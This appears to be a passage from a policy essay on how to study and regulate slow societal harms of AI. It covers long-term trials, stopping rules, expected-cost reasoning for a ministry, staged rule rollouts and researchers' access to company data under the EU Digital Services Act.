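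Yearly enrolment cannot make a ten-year effect appear in less than ten years. It is also expensive, because detecting a difference of 0.05 SD between the effects in two yearly groups would take about 25,000 pupils in each. Any difference might not be due to newer AI models, since schools and pupils' habits would also have changed. Enrolling a larger group every three years would cost less per comparison than enrolling one every year, but changes would be detected later.

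### Looking at the results before the end

Researchers can examine the results while a trial is still running, which is called an interim analysis. The Women's Health Initiative stopped its trial of combined hormones early after such an analysis. But each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If researchers check five times, each time after an equal amount of new data, and always use the usual 5% threshold, they will get at least one false alarm about 14% of the time.

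A stopping rule, set in advance, prevents this by requiring stronger evidence at earlier checks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one common rule in 1979. With five checks, it requires a difference of about 4.56 standard errors at the first, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04. The rule keeps the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%, and the trial needs only about 3% more participants than one with a single analysis at the end.

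Consider a ten-year trial that assigns 2,200 pupils individually and checks their reasoning every two years. Its standard error would be about 0.043 SD. If AI users lose 0.02 SD every six months and never recover, the results would look like this:

| Year | True gap | Gap in standard errors | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 SD | 1.9 | 4.56 |
| 4 | 0.16 SD | 3.8 | 3.23 |
| 6 | 0.24 SD | 5.6 | 2.63 |

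If pupils kept to their assigned condition and few dropped out, the trial would have about a 70% chance of detecting the harm by year 4 and would almost certainly detect it by year 6.

Researchers should be much slower to stop a study because it has found nothing. Many medical trials end early when success looks unlikely, which saves money and spares patients a useless treatment. A rule like that would have ended the Cambridge-Somerville study after its null results in 1948 or 1956, before anyone could look for harm to its participants in middle age.

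Stopping a trial for harm also has drawbacks. A trial that stops at the first alarming result tends to exaggerate the effect, because chance helped push the result over the threshold. Researchers may also not learn whether the harm would have grown or faded. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar gap at technology companies, where teams quickly end experiments that are obviously going badly and so have less evidence about the long-term effects of harmful changes than of beneficial ones. Researchers could lose less information by advising the AI group to stop using the product but continuing to test everyone.

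Publishing interim results would help people outside the trial. CGD proposes a public registry where researchers post results partway through a trial, before the finished paper. But participants could read them too. If parents learned that AI users were slightly behind, some would withdraw their children or ban the chatbot, and the rest of the trial would become less informative. An independent committee could examine the results privately and publish them once they crossed the threshold, but the public would have to wait for evidence that already existed.

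### Recording what people used

A long study also needs a record of which AI each participant used and when. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted companies to label every version and keep it available to researchers for the length of a study. This seems realistic for a three-month trial, but in a twenty-year study researchers would have to record version changes instead. CGD suggests its registry list the models used in every AI trial.

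A list of product names would mean little to a reader in 2047, so researchers could give each product the same 200 homework questions every month and save the replies. They might find that one version gave complete answers to 180 questions and the next to only 60. They could then examine, across dozens of versions from several companies, whether pupils learned less when the product gave complete answers more often. If so, the finding would apply to any later product tested in the same way.

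Researchers still cannot tell from good records alone which change caused what. If a company updates its chatbot for everyone in September and exam results fall the next summer, the cause might be the update or a harder exam. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often release products in stages anyway. If a company drew lots to decide which schools received an update first, researchers could compare the schools until the rest received it. With a gap of a few weeks, they could see whether pupils began asking for more complete answers. To detect effects on learning that took a year to appear, they would need the company to hold back the update for that long.

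## What should be decided while the evidence is still coming in?

Governments and schools have to make most of their decisions about AI before any long-term study has results. Restricting a harmless product deprives people of its benefits, but if they wait to restrict a harmful one, they may be unable to undo the damage. Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence should be before a government acts, but much less about rules that would produce better evidence.

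### Easy to change, or easy to understand

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this problem the "dilemma of control". He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", because nobody can predict the social effects of a new technology. By the time those effects are visible, society depends on the technology too much to change course easily. A benefits office can go back to its caseworkers after a year of using AI, but not once they have retired. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that controlling a risk takes legal authority and political support, so clear knowledge of a harm may not be enough.

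Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that researchers often cite the dilemma without engaging deeply with his work. Collingridge put little faith in better forecasts and preferred decisions that are easy to reverse, so that a society can still correct a mistake after discovering it. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) also mentions flexible regulation as a way out of the dilemma, but it adds predicting a technology's possible futures as early as possible, the approach Collingridge doubted.

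The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm, but one that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work.

The dilemma is especially hard for slow harms. Bengio and colleagues consider it highly speculative that many people's loss of independent judgement could add up to wider harm to society, and note that researchers lack methods to measure such an effect. A government that requires conclusive evidence of this harm before acting could be waiting for a study that nobody knows how to run.

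### Does asking for proof favour doing nothing?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks, because researchers study what they can measure and companies disclose what suits them. Trials of AI use are an example, since almost none of them examines institutions. A government that acted only on strong evidence would therefore neglect harm to institutions, however serious.

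Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." But tobacco is an imperfect precedent, because the industry was disputing strong evidence and the evidence of slow harm from AI is still weak. Doll and Hill had already linked smoking to lung cancer when a cancer doctor urged the US Congress in 1965 not to act without "reasonably positive evidence".

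Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what companies may do with AI, for example by banning companion chatbots for children. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them report how people use a product. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner, because those rules cost little and produce the missing evidence.

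Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors want "highly committal" policies to meet a high standard of evidence. This is reasonable, since a decision that is hard to undo deserves more proof. Bommasani's group also calls for monitoring and incident reporting, so its position on process rules is fairly close to that of Casper and colleagues. But Casper and colleagues object that the group does not say what regulators should do to bring about this monitoring and reporting.

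Process rules have drawbacks too. Companies have to fill in the forms, and some fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to take many of these steps, and that if a democracy adopts stricter rules because of the information, the information has served its purpose.

### Who has to prove what?

The World Happiness Report that argues social media is harming adolescents also contains a chapter urging caution. In that chapter, *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) examined the evidence that three American organisations had used in reports on social media and adolescents. The reports cited 617 journal articles in total, but only four appeared in all three. Of the 355 articles mainly about social media's effects,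 just 17% used methods that could plausibly establish cause. One organisation supported a claim about endless scrolling with a study of Mexican-American teenagers' self-control that had reached no conclusions about social media.

The National Academies and the US Surgeon General's office drew on similar kinds of research about social media and gave very different advice. The National Academies found that the evidence did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population, and cautioned against strict age limits. The Surgeon General's office concluded that social media had not been shown to be safe enough, called children "unknowing participants in a decades-long experiment", and urged governments to limit their access.

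Both findings can be true. The two bodies disagree about whether the people who want a restriction or the companies that sell the product must supply the proof. More studies of the usual quality will not settle this, because each side can still say the other has failed to prove its case.

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski accept that governments must act on incomplete information, but they worry that overstated evidence leads to badly aimed rules. An age limit, for instance, might cut off teenagers who benefit from online contact while leaving harmful features in place. They also point out that showing a problem exists does not show that any particular remedy works.

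Orben and Matias (2025) argue in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* for testing remedies much earlier. According to the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, they want to break a cycle in which technology companies underfund safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack the data and money to produce causal evidence in time. Without that evidence, governments struggle to regulate, so companies have even less reason to pay for the research.

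Orben and Matias propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence". A panel of affected people, or a "science court" of experts who make rapid assessments, would decide how much evidence is enough to start testing remedies. It would require less evidence if a company had obstructed independent research and hidden its own safety tests. An independent body could also publish lists of products ranked by potential harm, as already happens with chemicals. These lists would give companies a reason to develop safer products.

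The lower standard applies to testing a remedy, so it is easier to defend than a lower standard for bans. If a panel suspected that chatbots that write whole essays weaken pupils' reasoning, some schools could try a version that only gives hints. If the suspicion proved wrong, those pupils would have used a slightly less convenient chatbot for a term.

Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* explains how a public register of possible harms could work. People would report their experiences, and a suspected harm would move up, down or off the list as evidence arrived. Such a register works well for harms that people notice, such as a chatbot encouraging a distressed teenager. People wouldn't notice their reasoning weaken by 0.02 SD over a few months, so a register of slow harms would need regular testing as well as reports.

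### A ministry's choice

A small calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a ministry could let AI decide claims in all its benefits offices. It is running a trial in a few of them, and must decide what the rest should do until the trial reports. If the AI is harmless, it saves £10 million a year. If it is harmful, its mistakes cost £10 million a year more than it saves, and the ministry will withdraw it when the trial reports. There may also be lasting damage, such as the cost of rebuilding a workforce that can handle claims. If *p* is the probability that the AI is harmful and *T* is the number of years until the trial reports, the expected costs in millions of pounds are:

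holding back = (1 − *p*) × 10 × *T*

going ahead = *p* × (10 × *T* + lasting damage)

| Probability of harm | Years until the trial reports | Lasting damage | Cost of holding back | Cost of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| 60% | 3 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| 20% | 10 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 20% | 10 | 500 | 80 | 120 |
| 5% | 10 | 500 | 95 | 30 |
| 20% | 30 | 500 | 240 | 160 |

When the ministry can undo all the damage, it should hold back only if harm is more likely than not. With £500 million of lasting damage and a ten-year wait, it should hold back if the probability of harm is above one in seven, or about 14%. Evidence that raised the probability to 20% would then justify holding back, even if it fell far short of statistical significance. It therefore makes little sense to require the same standard of proof for every decision.

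How long a trial takes can change whether the ministry should go ahead or hold back until the results arrive. If experienced caseworkers leave after about five years, the ministry can go ahead during a three-year trial, because the results will arrive while it can still reverse course. The results of a ten-year trial would arrive too late, so holding back costs less. But if the trial takes thirty years, holding back until it ends would lose savings that outweigh the risk of going ahead.

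The calculation becomes unreliable when the possible loss is very large and its probability is a guess. A one in 10,000 chance of losing £2 trillion has an expected cost of £200 million, twice the cost of holding back for ten years. If the chance is one in a million, the expected cost is £2 million. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for a harm such as citizens permanently losing influence over their government.

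The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to policy built on such guesses. Casper and colleagues quote them on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks): "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Their objection is weaker for harm to pupils' learning, where trials provide some data, than for harm to institutions.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning steps that help a society cope with whatever happens. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies could concentrate power and create single points of failure. If so, a restriction meant to prevent one slow harm could cause another. Resilience is useful under many different forecasts.

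The ministry might build resilience by keeping human caseworkers in a tenth of its offices. Suppose those caseworkers could train others, and that this would cut the lasting damage from £500 million to £200 million. With a 20% probability of harm and a ten-year wait, the expected cost would be £66 million, compared with £80 million for holding back everywhere and £120 million for going ahead everywhere. If the ministry chose those offices by lottery, they would also provide a comparison group.

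But resilience costs money every year and brings little visible benefit until something goes wrong, so a ministry looking for savings would be tempted to close those offices first. Resilience also doesn't reveal harms, so somebody still has to compare the two kinds of office and act on what they find.

### Rules that produce evidence

A government can design a rule so that its introduction works as an experiment. In 1998 Mexico began paying cash to poor families in 320 villages, chosen by lottery, about a year and a half before it paid families in 186 others. Researchers could compare the two sets of villages in the meantime, and every village eventually joined.

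A rule about AI could start in the same way. Suppose a government wants pupils to write without AI one day a week. It could use a lottery to choose half of its school districts to start in 2027, and introduce the rule in the rest in 2030. If pupils in the early districts became better at writing unaided, that would show that the rule worked and suggest that AI had been holding them back. Orben likewise argues that testing remedies can help pinpoint harms, so researchers need not finish proving the harm before testing remedies for it.

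If the scores did not change, the result would be harder to interpret, because AI might be harmless, pupils might be ignoring the rule at home, or three years might be too short. The method can't test a rule that has to apply to the whole country at once, such as a limit on AI in national ministries. If a government has too few inspectors to start everywhere, a lottery is also a fair way to choose where to start, as it was for allocating housing vouchers.

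Governments can also agree in advance what they will do if a measure gets worse. AI companies already make "if-then" commitments of this kind. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks set out extra safeguards, such as limits on access, for more capable models. Most such initiatives are voluntary, so a company can usually revise its threshold as its models approach it.

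For slow harms, the trigger would be a change in society rather than a new ability in a model. The ministry might promise to stop extending its AI system and to hire more caseworkers if staff caught fewer than 70% of the errors that auditors plant in their files. If the figure has a 5% chance of falling below 70% by luck alone in any one year, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 40%. Requiring two bad years in a row cuts this to about 2%, provided one year's luck doesn't affect the next, but it delays a true alarm by a year.

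Agreeing on a trigger is easier before officials and companies know whom it will hurt. The agreement should also include an end date for any restriction. For example, a ban on a classroom chatbot could expire after four years unless new results supported it, which would make a useless rule less likely to persist. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski similarly suggest that people writing scientific reports could state beforehand what evidence would change their conclusions.

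### Getting data from the companies

AI companies know far more than anyone else about how people use their products. Bengio and colleagues say that limited access to real conversations prevents independent researchers from evaluating how chatbots affect users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, recommends that governments generate evidence by setting up reporting systems for leading developers. Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, including a duty to monitor a product after its release and report on its uses and effects. In February 2025 they found that duty in the European Union but not in Brazil, Canada, China, South Korea, Britain or the United States.

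The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) also gives outside researchers rights to data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for internal data as well as public data. They apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and data security before sending the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes to the request to protect trade secrets or the security of its service.

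Companies have not always honored the older right to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome for researchers. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers' access.

The DSA fits chatbots poorly. It covers a chatbot only if the service counts as a platform or search engine and the Commission designates it as very large. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. But designating ChatGPT as a search engine might not cover conversations in which a pupil asks for an essay. Researchers must also show that their project concerns a "systemic risk" to the EU. The act's list of such risks includes harm to elections, children and mental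 well-being, but does not mention weaker reasoning in adults.

Company data also leaves out most of the outcomes that matter. A chat log may show that a pupil asked for 200 finished essays, but not how well the pupil writes without help. Researchers running a cohort study could ask participants to request their chat histories, which European data protection law entitles them to do, and compare the histories with test results. Participants would have to repeat the request every year or so, because a company may delete old conversations or go out of business.

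When a company refuses to share data, a government can learn something from the refusal. Suppose the ministry puts the probability that an AI system is harmful at 10%. If 80% of companies with harmful systems would withhold their data, compared with 40% of companies with harmless ones, a refusal raises the probability to 18%. In the example with a ten-year wait and £500 million of lasting damage, that would be enough to justify holding back. This supports Orben and Matias's proposal to require less evidence when a company obstructs research, and gives companies with harmless products a reason to open their records. But if nearly every company refuses, the government learns almost nothing from a refusal and will have to make disclosure compulsory.
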